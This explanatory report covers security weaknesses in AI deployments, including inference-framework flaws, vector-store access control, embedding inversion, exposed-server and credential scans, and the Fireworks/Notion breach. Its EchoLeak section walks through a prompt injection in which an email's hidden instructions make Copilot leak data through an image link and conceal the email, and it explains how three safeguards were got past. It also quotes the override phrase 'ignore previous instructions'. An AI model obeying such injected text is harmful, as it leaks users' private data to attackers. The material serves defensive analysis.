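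GCVE recommends that owners who can't upgrade immediately return to local-only access, require a login for the two functions, or block outgoing connections. A login won't stop a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen an employee's password. Blocking outgoing connections prevents the server from sending the stolen memory to an attacker, but it also prevents Ollama from downloading models, so an administrator has to allow exceptions or copy the files by hand.

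### One mistake in six frameworks

Firms with heavier traffic often run a model across several processors or machines, using a more elaborate model server called an inference framework. Its parts constantly send each other messages. In 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, found that the parts of Meta's Llama Stack did this through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, using a function that receives a message and turns it into a Python object. The function uses pickle, so a message could carry code, as a pickle model file can. The connection also had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could run commands on the server without persuading an employee to download or open anything.

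Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other frameworks. Developers had copied code from each other's projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in the SGLang framework, for example, begins with "Adapted from vLLM". When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November 2025, the status of the fixes was as follows.

| Framework | Maintainer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
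| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a safe new engine the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a plain data format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research software) | None |

These repairs are not equally strong. JSON and msgpack messages can contain only data, but developers have to rewrite any code that sends whole Python objects. In Nvidia's repair, the sender attaches a short value calculated from the message and a shared secret, and the receiver rejects any message whose value is wrong. This blocks people who don't have the secret, but someone who steals it might still be able to send code. vLLM's repair presumably doesn't protect anyone who switches back to the old engine.

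Isolation helps with all six. Oligo advises administrators to restrict these connections to a particular internal network so that no one can reach them from the internet. Many administrators had not done this. It takes little work when all the machines are in one place, and more when they are spread over several sites. It doesn't protect against an intruder who is already on the internal network, as the Binance attackers were.

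Oligo filmed working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but named no victims. The four repaired frameworks each have a CVE number, while SGLang's incomplete repair and Sarathi-Serve's unrepaired flaw have none. A tally of CVE numbers would therefore count one copied mistake four times and omit the two projects that were still vulnerable. Severity scores are also inconsistent, since The Hacker News gives both 6.3 and 9.3 for the flaw in Meta's software.

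### Whose documents the search returns

The lists of numbers in the insurer's vector store are called vectors, or embeddings, and the program that produces them is an embedding model. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the search works. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

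where *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. If every vector has length 1, the bottom half of the fraction disappears.

Suppose a trainee asks what people at the firm earn, and the embedding model turns the question into the vector (0.8, 0.6). The directors' contracts are at (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity to the question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The staff pay scale, at (1, 0), scores 0.80, and a leaflet about pensions, at (0, 1), scores 0.60. If the application fetches the two closest passages, it adds the directors' contracts and the pay scale to the model's input. Because the calculation doesn't depend on who asked, the trainee gets an answer based on both.

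A permission list in the system that originally held the contracts would have stopped the trainee from reading them, but the vector store has such a list only if somebody built one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), vector databases were released without the access controls that ordinary databases had developed over forty years, and early releases of several had no authentication. Requiring a login would not stop the trainee, because the chatbot, not the trainee, logs in to the store. The insurer has to label each passage with the roles that may read it, and the search has to return only passages that the user's role may read.

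The simplest way is to search first and then remove whatever the user isn't allowed to see. In the example, the application would fetch the same two passages and drop the contracts, leaving only the pay scale. The trainee would miss the pension leaflet, which they were allowed to see and might have found useful. If the closest passages are all confidential, the trainee gets nothing, even when the store contains a good public answer that matches the query slightly less closely.

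Searching only the permitted passages avoids this but takes more resources. A large store is fast because its index maps which vectors are near each other, so the software doesn't have to compare the question with every passage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) considers building a separate index for every combination of roles. Each search would then cover only permitted passages, but the store would keep ten copies of a passage that ten roles share, and switching between indexes takes time. The paper uses this design as an ideal for comparison and favours dividing the passages into groups by who may read them. The software then searches each group open to the user and combines the results.

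Permissions also change when people move between departments or leave. If the insurer copies its permission lists into the vector store once a week, someone who left HR on Monday may be able to search personnel files until the lists are copied again. Checking with the HR system for each question would prevent this but slow down every answer.

A permission that covers a whole document can also be too coarse. The trainee may be entitled to read meeting minutes that mention a colleague's illness in one paragraph. *Permit* (2026) notes that many systems deal with this by redacting sensitive details from the final answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that ordinary permission rules have little control over what a model writes once the text is in its input, and describes methods that remove the sensitive details before the model receives them.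 Such a filter will sometimes miss a detail or delete one that the user needed. Another review, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), finds that such protections commonly make a system slower, less useful or worse at finding the right text.

These works are about design and don't establish how often employees receive documents they should not have seen. That would be hard to find out with a survey, because a trainee who reads a director's contract, for example, has little reason to report it and may not realise it was confidential. The exchange also looks ordinary in the logs.

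### Turning vectors back into text

Embedding inversion reconstructs text from its vector, the list of numbers that represents it. A firm that keeps its documents in-house but gives their vectors to an outside search company may therefore still expose what the documents say. The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. They trained a language model to guess a passage from its vector. Software then converts the guess into a vector, compares it with the original vector, and revises the guess to bring the two closer. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the result shows that a vector can be turned back into most of its text.

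*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) explains that vec2text, the original method, needs a newly trained model for each embedding model an attacker wants to reverse. Training takes five million passages, and the attacker has to query the embedding model to get a vector for each one. The attacker also needs the stolen vectors and, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out, access to the embedding model that produced them. That access is easy to get when the firm uses a commercial model that anyone can pay to query.

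Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models and compared them with an older open one. They tested 800 samples of each of five kinds of text, all 60 to 80 characters long. A reconstruction counted only if it matched the original exactly, apart from capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. The attack recovered the most text from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, including 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones.

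These percentages are hard to apply to the insurer's store. Each sample was only about a dozen words long, whereas a stored passage is often a paragraph or more, and longer text is probably harder to recover word for word. However, a reconstruction that gets the patient's name and diagnosis right but one preposition wrong would fail the test and still be a serious leak. Elaasar and Lopes caution that they tested a single configuration of one attack, and that the results are not rates for recovering sensitive facts.

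*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* presents ZSinvert, a method for reconstructing text from embeddings that works on any embedding model without fresh training for each. The researchers tested it on a public collection of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They report that sensitive information leaked at a rate above 80% for every embedding model they tested. *ALGEN* (2025) reduces the attacker's work by learning from a small number of samples how to translate stolen embeddings into a form that an existing reconstruction model can read. It also lists ways an attacker might get the embeddings, such as through a database that an insider has misconfigured or by taking over an AI agent's connection to the database.

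Disguising the vectors has not worked very well. Adding random noise makes inversion harder, and vec2text in particular copes poorly with it, but noise also moves the vectors around and so makes the search less accurate. Another proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number. This keeps the search results in the same order, because cosine similarity ignores length, but the same fact defeats it. If *s* is the secret number and *v* the vector, then

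*sv* / |*sv*| = *v* / |*v*| for any positive *s*,

so a thief can remove the secret by dividing each vector by its length. Ordinary encryption protects a stolen backup, but the database normally needs readable vectors while it searches. Methods for searching encrypted vectors exist, with the same sorts of cost in speed or accuracy as other protections.

The insurer's thief would seldom bother with inversion, because most stores keep the text next to the vectors. Inversion research matters more to a firm deciding how to treat a leak of vectors alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that vectors made from claims notes are still personal data under Indian law, and that they don't fit the EU's definition of pseudonymised data, which EU law treats as safer to handle. A firm should protect its vector store with the same logins and permission checks as the original documents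 and, if the vectors leak, assume that it has lost the documents too. If it records the leak as a loss of meaningless numbers, the incident may never appear in its breach count.

### EchoLeak and the assistant's own access

Permission checks keep the trainee away from the directors' contracts. They don't help when the chatbot is working for a director, who may read everything, while following instructions from a stranger. EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. Researchers at the company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. Only an organisation's own staff can put questions to its Copilot, but anyone in the world can send those staff an email. In outline, the attack worked like this:

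1. The attacker sent an employee an email about routine matters such as staff leave. It contained instructions that read as though they were meant for the employee.
2. Later the employee asked Copilot about one of those matters. Copilot's search found the email and added it to the model's input, along with internal material. As SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out, the employee did not need to have opened the email.
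3. The model followed the instructions. It took sensitive information from its input and put it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and in doing so sent the address, with the information inside it, towards the attacker's server.

Microsoft had safeguards against most of this. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections, a filter removed links to outside sites from answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved addresses. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how his team got past all three. The email never mentioned AI, so the classifier did not flag it. The filter did not catch links written in one particular format, and one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that could forward requests to another site.

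No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in service, but they mean the researchers' demonstration. They also report that Microsoft had no evidence of real attacks. According to GCVE (2025), CISA recorded no known exploitation on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. This is somewhat better evidence than the similar entry for Ollama, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and could look for signs of an attack across all its customers, while nobody can inspect every Ollama server. But Microsoft had a reason to want a reassuring answer, and the attack included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email.

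Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public, so customers didn't need to install anything. As far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator setting or employee action would have prevented the attack before the fix.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had seen simpler versions of the EchoLeak attack in a dozen other products. He attributes them to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the leak, but each is there because people find it useful.

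Keeping outside text away from the assistant is the most thorough approach. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had been designed never to use emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. But customers' emails are much of what the insurer's claims handlers need help with. The insurer could let the chatbot use either outside emails or internal documents for a given answer, but not both. A handler who wanted to check a customer's complaint against the claims manual would then have to do it by hand or ask for an exception.

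Restricting an AI system's access to tools limits what an attacker can take. An insurer's chatbot that helps with one claim could use an account that can read that claim's file but can't open other files or change anything in the claims database. An injected instruction might still work, but the attacker would get one customer's file instead of everyone's. The insurer would have more accounts to manage, and the chatbot could no longer answer questions that span many claims, such as how often a particular repair firm overcharges.

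An application can also limit what data leaves it by refusing to display images from other sites, or by asking the user before it contacts one. Copilot had a list of approved addresses, but data could still get out through one forwarding service on the list. Asking the user works only if people read the question, and someone who sees twenty a day will probably start clicking yes.

Other defences are meant to make the model more resistant. Developers can label outside text and tell the model never to follow instructions in it, but the model may follow them anyway. Classifiers have to recognise attacks that may look like ordinary business emails, and Ravia points out that good training examples are scarce. Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences against the parts of the EchoLeak attack, but ran no experiments. They expected labelling to help with the injected instructions but not to stop the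 automatic leak at the end. They expected strict limits on outgoing requests to stop that leak.

Limits on outgoing requests also suit Copilot better than they would suit the insurer's chatbot. Copilot could not send email by itself at the time, so the attackers had to get data out covertly through an image. The insurer's chatbot is connected to email so that it can write to customers, and an injected instruction could tell it to send a message. Blocking outgoing email would also stop it from writing to customers. The insurer could instead restrict the chatbot to addresses already on the claim or have an employee approve each message, though approval would use up some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

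## Scans for exposed servers and leaked credentials

Cyera demonstrated its Ollama attack on a server it had set up. Researchers scan the internet to find out how many real servers strangers could reach. Others search public code, web pages and datasets for keys that anyone could copy. The totals are large, but published counts of open Ollama servers alone range from 1,139 to about 300,000.

### How a scan finds an open server

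IPv4, the older and still very common system for numbering machines on the internet, has about 4.3 billion addresses. One well-connected computer can try them all within hours. If the insurer's engineer had put the chatbot's model server online without a password, a scan could find it in three steps:

1. A program tries to connect to each address on a particular port, a numbered channel on which a service listens. Ollama normally uses port 11434.
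2. If something accepts the connection, the program looks for a known sign in the reply. An Ollama server answers a plain web request with the words "Ollama is running". For other software the sign may be the title of a web page.
3. The program asks for something an outsider shouldn't get, such as a list of the installed models, without giving a password. If the server returns the list, it requires no login for that function.

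Many researchers skip the first two steps and search an index instead. Companies such as Censys, Shodan and FOFA scan the internet continuously and sell access to the results. Researchers can get a total from an index within minutes, though some entries may describe machines that have since gone offline or been password-protected. The third step needs more care, because it means sending requests to strangers' computers. Some researchers test only a sample, and others don't test at all.

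A scan can also mistake a decoy for a real server. Security firms run decoy servers that imitate popular software to attract attackers, and a good decoy shows the same signs as the real software.

### Why the Ollama counts disagree

Ollama accepts outside connections only when its settings allow them, whether by choice or oversight. Hou, Han and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama servers in FOFA's index as of 20 April 2025 (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). In September 2025, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported 1,139. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys counted 175,108 over 293 days in their joint project, *Silent Brothers*. One scan in April 2026 found about 25,000, and Cyera reported about 300,000 in May 2026.

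The number of exposed servers a team reports can depend heavily on how long it scans. If 1,000 servers are always online and 100 new ones appear each day that their owners close by evening, a scan on any one day finds at most 1,100. A team that scans for 293 days and counts every server it has seen finds 30,300, although no more than 1,100 were ever open at once.

SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million sightings of its 175,108 Ollama hosts. It saw about 63,000 of the hosts (36%) only once, and these accounted for less than 1% of the sightings. It saw about 23,000 (13%) more than 100 times, and these accounted for nearly 76%. The total of 175,108 therefore includes every address where an Ollama server appeared at some point, and 23,000 is a better guide to how many stayed open. The single scan of April 2026 found close to 23,000.

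A count of addresses can't be converted into a number of companies. Home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, so the same home computer may be counted again under each new address. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home providers. By another, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and 32% were with the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% or 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

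Talos's count of 1,139 must be incomplete, because the roughly 23,000 persistent hosts were online in the same year. Talos searched Shodan and may have missed many hosts because its search matched only some of the signs of an Ollama server or covered only part of the index.

Cyera's count of 300,000 reachable Ollama servers is twelve times the count from a scan a month earlier. Growth can't explain that rise, so the two scans probably used different detection rules, different time windows or both. The doubling from 155,423 thirteen months earlier is more plausible, since Ollama was becoming more popular. The 300,000 may also include servers without the memory flaw, because installing version 0.17.1 protected a server from the flaw but didn't necessarily make it unreachable.

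The word "exposed" can also mislead, because a reachable server may have no model installed or may sit behind a proxy that blocks unauthorized users. SentinelLABS tracked the share of hosts that were serving a model when scanned. The share was high at small cloud providers and lower on home networks, where people seemed to collect models and run them occasionally.

### What a stranger could do there

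Hou and colleagues went on to test whether the services they had found would answer. Their full list had 320,102 services running 15 programs, including Ollama. For 13 of these programs they tested a sample, aiming for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula for the sample size is

*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1) / *N*), where *n*₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

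and *N* is the number of services found. It gives 384 for Ollama and 36 for Llamafile, a program with only 39 services, which match the samples the researchers used. They then sent the sampled services requests without logging in. These are some of the results:

| Program | Services found | Sample | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80.5%) |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 (0.5%) |
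| Jan | 28,445 | 380 | 5 (1.3%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14.0%) |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 42 (11.2%) |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 60 (16.2%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (2.8%) |

The paper reports that Ollama answered 80.5% of requests. That figure is more likely the share of servers that answered at least one request, because at most 75.3% of servers answered any single request.

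If the shares measured in testing held for every service found, about 133,000 of the 312,000 services running the tested programs would have answered without a login, including about 125,000 Ollama servers. The headline total of 320,102 is more than twice as large, mostly because it includes programs such as Open WebUI, a web page for chatting with models, which many people put online but which rarely answered without a login.

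The total may also include duplicates and mistakes. More than 6,200 services shared one domain name and two addresses. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to hosting companies that reuse a ready-made installation. They identified Jan, a chat program, by looking for the word "Jan" in page titles on port 3000, which could also match other pages, though they checked some results by hand and refined their searches.

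Listing models worked on 75.3% of the sampled Ollama servers, generating text on 57.3%, publishing a model on 54.2% and creating one on 8.6%. Cyera's memory attack requires both creating and publishing a model, so taken at face value, these results mean it could have worked on at most about 13,000 of the servers.

The results are odd, though. Only 2.3% of the servers returned their version number, which an open Ollama server normally returns to anyone who requests it. Hou and colleagues suggest that owners had locked some functions, but an owner who hid the version number would be unlikely to let strangers generate text. Some of the test requests may have been badly formed, or some of the servers may have been decoys that imitated only part of Ollama. The count of 125,000 open servers in April 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the 23,000 persistent hosts that SentinelLABS saw that year.

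A more recent scan instead checked for an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a password before the web server sends anything. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had such a gate. Many programs instead send everyone a login page and refuse to do more until the user signs in. These could fail Mysterium's test, so the remaining 98% may include many protected services.

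These percentages don't measure how much private data outsiders could reach. SentinelLABS found that 48% of its hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to have other software carry out actions. This means the installed model supports tool calling, not that anyone had connected it to a database. Some hosts had both a chat model and an embedding model, which suggests a document search like the insurer's. A stranger could ask such a server for a summary of the project roadmap. If a server had no documents connected to it, the owner would mostly lose computing time, though other users' prompts could still leak through a flaw like the one Cyera reported.

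### Secrets used and secrets leaked

Scans for credentials have a similar problem with definitions. Gu and colleagues collected the code, container images and descriptions of 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. On Hugging Face, 132,853 of the applications used a total of 253,755 secrets. That total is not a count of leaks, because it includes every secret that developers had stored on the settings page, as Hugging Face advises.

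The researchers checked 500 of the 936 suspected log leaks by hand and confirmed 94. If the same share held for all 936, about 176 applications would have been printing a usable secret in a public log, or roughly one in 750 of those that used secrets. The researchers confirmed no such leaks among the 3,772 Replicate applications with available logs.

Their software also missed some leaks. When they examined 100 high-risk applications it had not flagged, they found two that leaked secrets. They took this as a sign that the software misses little, but a 2% miss rate across all 30,876 applications that both used secrets and wrote logs would mean about 600 missed leaks, several times as many as it caught. The true number is probably lower because the 100 applications came from an unusually risky subgroup, but 176 is still a weak estimate of how many applications leak secrets.

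Keys written directly into an application were more common. The researchers found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications, about 0.5% of the total. Hugging Face already checks its repositories with TruffleHog, an open-source program for finding secrets, but 2,934 of the tokens were in source code on its site. Others were in container images, where a check of the source code would not find them. A detection tool recognised all the tokens counted here, but some may have been cancelled long before.

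Chen and colleagues show that many apparent leaks turn out not to be leaks when examined more closely. They randomly sampled a tenth of the 170,226 agent skills on the marketplace SkillsMP and narrowed the sample in stages.

| Stage | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Text or code contained a credential-related keyword | 8,679 |
| Software analysis suggested unsafe handling | 3,156 |
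| Suspicious behaviour in a test with fake keys | 1,427 |
| Three reviewers confirmed a problem | 520 |

More than half of the skills contained a keyword, which is unsurprising because any skill that uses an online service will probably mention a token or an API key. The reviewers cleared 907 of the 1,427 skills that still looked suspicious after a live test. A skill can have a legitimate reason to send a key. For example, one that fetches weather forecasts has to send its key to the weather service. The 520 confirmed cases are 6% of the skills with keyword matches and 3.1% of the sample.

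Of the 520 skills, 437 were carelessly written and 83 were malicious. Only 107 contained a developer's own key. Most of the others put the keys of whoever ran the skill at risk. Because the sample was random, we can estimate that about 5,200 skills across the marketplace are affected. We can't estimate from it how many people had installed an affected skill or lost a key.

Some scans stop after the keyword stage. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of posts and comments on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post, and reported 25,376 potential security issues. A single agent produced almost a third of these (8,118), so the total is a poor measure of how a typical agent behaved. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a few operators were running automated tools.

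Only 572 of the matches, from 101 agents, looked like API keys, and these may include repeats because more than half of the site's comments were exact copies of templates. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing whether any of the keys worked. Another 5,105 matches contained a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", which suggests an attempted attack rather than a leak. A further 6,128 were references to system prompts, some of which may have been only mentions.

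### From a matching string to a working key

Scanners look for patterns, such as a fixed prefix followed by a certain number of characters. Other strings can match these patterns, including made-up keys in documentation and the long random codes that identify visitors or files on web pages. A genuine key may also no longer work because its owner has cancelled it.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) used TruffleHog to search the public pages of about ten million popular websites for keys to 14 services. They tested each possible key by sending a harmless request to its service. Amazon's cloud service, for example, can identify the account a key belongs to without revealing what is in the account. Of about two million possible keys, 1,748 (0.09%) worked.

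Most of the false alarms came from the pattern for GitHub tokens, which matched any string of 40 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f). Of the 1.9 million strings it matched, 119 were working tokens. Cloudflare's pattern was also very loose, with 20 working keys among 45,046 candidates. Excluding these two services, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates worked, or about 21%. The rate for OpenAI was similar, with 181 of 1,037 working. OpenAI's keys have a distinctive format, so most of the failures were probably real keys that their owners had cancelled or replaced. For the messaging service Telegram, 186 of 219 candidates worked.

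How much to discount an untested count therefore depends on how specific the pattern is and how quickly owners cancel their keys. Demir and colleagues call their total a lower bound because they tested keys for only 14 services, while the scanner had found 557 types of credential. The working keys had been public for 12 months on average. After the researchers notified the owners, about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks, which suggests that many owners had not known their keys were exposed.

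Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, applied the same sort of test to AI training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a scan of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets. The scan found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. Truffle Security sells secret scanning and has an interest in reporting a large number, but a count of working credentials is much stronger evidence than a count of matches.

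Working credentials vary widely in how much they expose. The datasets contained 3,343 Amazon keys that passed the identity check, but only 907 of them could list any storage folders. Of 6,802 logins for MongoDB, a popular database program, 6,121 still worked. Half of the databases measured held less than 2.8 megabytes, and many had names that suggested tutorials or hobby projects. A few were much larger, and the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. One credential could matter more than almost all the others combined, because it gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data covering, by Ayrey's estimate, about 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

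Training datasets often include copies of web pages and public code, so many of these keys had probably leaked elsewhere first. The copying makes them harder to remove. In one case, someone working at or for a Brazilian lending company had apparently pasted code with a live Amazon key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Other people copied that collection about 18 times, and the key in those copies would remain usable until it was cancelled.

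To check what some of the keys opened, Ayrey's team looked only at information such as the size of a database and did not read its contents. That was responsible, but it means the scan can't show what an intruder would have found in most of the accounts, or whether one had already been there.

### Figures from inside customers' accounts

All of these scans are run from the outside, and none starts with a list of organisations, so a count of open servers doesn't show how many organisations are exposed. For example, 23,000 open servers might belong to 23,000 careless firms or to a few hundred firms and many hobbyists. Orca Security, which sells cloud monitoring, can look inside its customers' cloud accounts and see software that no internet scan could reach. It can also give results as a share of organisations, and has reported that 62% had at least one AI software package with a known vulnerability.

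The 62% is a share of Orca's customers, and firms that pay for cloud monitoring are probably larger and more security-conscious than average. They may also run more software, which would make each of them more likely to have at least one vulnerable package. An organisation with one outdated library on a test machine counts the same as one with a flaw in its main chatbot.

Orca's figure also counts vulnerabilities, while the internet scans count exposures. An organisation can have either without the other, so averaging or adding the two kinds of figure would make no sense.

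### What people typed into public applications

Some scans look for personal data as well as credentials. Gu and colleagues found 9,372 applications whose code wrote users' input to a log. On Hugging Face, anyone could fetch the logs of a public application and read what its users had typed. The logged input included prompts for a language model in 5,755 of the applications, credentials such as OpenAI keys in 138, and medical information such as patient histories and medication in 62.

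The researchers got these numbers by reading code. They checked whether the contents of each input box reached a logging command, then had a language model judge from the box's label what people would type there. A box labelled "patient history" counts as medical even if nobody ever entered real patient information in it, so the count of 62 applications does not measure how many patients, if any, had their data exposed.

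A clearer example was an application that helped Wichita State University students choose a major. It was based on real student data and recorded what students submitted. An administrator's page showed those records to anyone with the password, which the developers had written into the public code. Gu and colleagues told the developers about the problem. They did not report any misuse.

### Secrets planted in two million prompts

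Scans can count exposed servers and leaked credentials, but they cannot show whether anyone has used them to steal data. A server without a login looks the same to a scanner whether or not intruders have used it, and copying a key leaves no trace on the page where it was exposed. To detect a theft from outside, a researcher needs bait that triggers an alert when a thief uses it.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a Dragos security experiment that Ars Technica covered in November 2026. Moore's team at the security company sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a canary token, a fake secret that alerts its owner when somebody tries to use it. The experiment ran from July to November, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The fake secrets included Amazon keys for an empty account, remote login passwords,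 unique web addresses and references to private code repositories.

Moore's team sent each secret to one provider, in one prompt, and never used it again. The team also controlled whatever the secret appeared to open. If somebody tried a password sent only to provider A, it must have leaked inside provider A or on the way there. An ordinary leaked key can't be traced this way, because its owner has usually stored it in several places.

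Moore reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and services that ignored Zero Data Retention, a setting meant to stop providers from keeping prompts after answering them. Faisal adds that the breached providers had not known about the breaches and that resellers, which pass customers' prompts on to other providers, were logging those prompts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that attackers used the planted secrets at all three providers, in some cases despite a Zero Data Retention setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, has removed three of them.

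Use of a planted web address or password is better evidence of theft than any scan can give. A visit to the address could still have come from a security filter or an AI tool that opens links automatically. An attempt to log in with the password is much harder to explain innocently, but it doesn't identify the thief, who could be an outside hacker or one of the provider's employees.

The experiment doesn't yield a breach rate either. Dividing three breaches by two million prompts would give a tiny, meaningless number, because one intruder at a provider may be able to read every prompt that passes through it. Calculating a rate would require the number of providers tested, and the result would apply to the wider market only if Moore's team had chosen a representative sample.

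For a single customer, the method is more useful than the totals. The insurer can't inspect its vendor's servers to check that the vendor really deletes prompts, but it could put its own fake password in an occasional prompt and set up an alarm that goes off if anyone tries it. If the alarm never went off, that wouldn't prove the prompts were safe, since a thief might copy them and ignore the password. If it did go off, the insurer would know somebody had read at least that prompt, and could start cancelling any real keys its employees had typed into prompts.

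## Case reports of AI data breaches

The planted secrets in Moore's experiment exposed thefts at three AI providers, but a planted secret shows little about how a thief got in or what else they took. To find that out, someone with access to the breached system has to investigate and publish the results. The affected company's notice is usually the best source because the company holds the logs, but it also has reasons to describe the damage as narrowly as it honestly can.

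### Fireworks AI and the Notion transcripts

Notion makes an app where teams keep notes, documents and task lists, with a built-in chatbot called Notion AI. On 9 November 2026 the company wrote to some of its customers to say that outsiders had obtained their chats. The chats were held by Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for other businesses, and nobody had broken into Notion itself. Many of the affected users had probably never heard of Fireworks AI.

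Attackers breached the AI company Fireworks twice in October. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The dates below come from that article, Notion's advisory *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Fireworks' bulletins.

| Date (2026) | Event |
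|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds the first intrusion |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first notice |
| 23 October | Attackers break into a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' development machines |
| 24 October | They reach those machines and take customer data; Fireworks detects them the same day |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small dataset, which contains only made-up test data |
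| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that the intruders may have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final dataset, and Notion finds chats in it |
| 9 November | Notion writes to affected customers; Fireworks updates its public notice |

In the first intrusion, attackers used Fireworks' own stolen credentials to reach secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of how well a model performs. When Fireworks published its first notice, it had seen no sign that account or model data had leaked.

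In the second intrusion, the attackers got in through Fireworks' cloud provider, moved to the company's development machines and ran their own program there. According to 杨, they reached data including invoices, billing addresses and account balances and, for a few customers, secrets, parts of datasets and the weights of unfinished models. Fireworks saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. Notion's advisory doesn't link the chats to either intrusion, but the second fits better because the attackers reached datasets in it.

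Notion cut the connection by the morning after it learned of the breach. But the attackers had reached the development machines nine days before Fireworks' first warning, and deleting the files at Fireworks could not recover a stolen copy. For four days, Notion also believed that no customer data was involved.

The chats reached Fireworks by a route that users could not see:

1. An employee asked Notion AI something, and Notion stored the exchange.
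2. Notion offered a feature called Insights, which shows administrators how their team uses AI. To produce it, Notion had to sort the stored chats into categories.
3. Notion sent transcripts to Fireworks, where a model did the sorting.
4. Fireworks kept a copy.
5. The attackers got into a dataset that included the copy.

The employee had their answer at the first step, and the later copying was done to produce a report for their administrator. If the insurer's staff had used Notion AI, their questions would have been exposed through one of Notion's suppliers, possibly because of a break-in at a fourth company, the cloud provider. An inventory of the insurer's own AI systems would not have included any of this.

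Notion discovered that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used", although Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep nothing (Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). Notion had made a similar promise to its Enterprise customers, but Cornelißen points out that it covered only the requests Notion sends to model providers. It did not cover features such as chat history and Insights, which work only if Notion stores the chats.

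Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, has since explained how the company's Zero Data Retention setting works. According to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026), the account-wide setting is off by default. Turning it on blocks new batch jobs, in which a customer uploads a file of many requests for the model to process, but customers must delete files from earlier jobs themselves. Qiao added that OpenAI, Amazon and Google handle batch files similarly.

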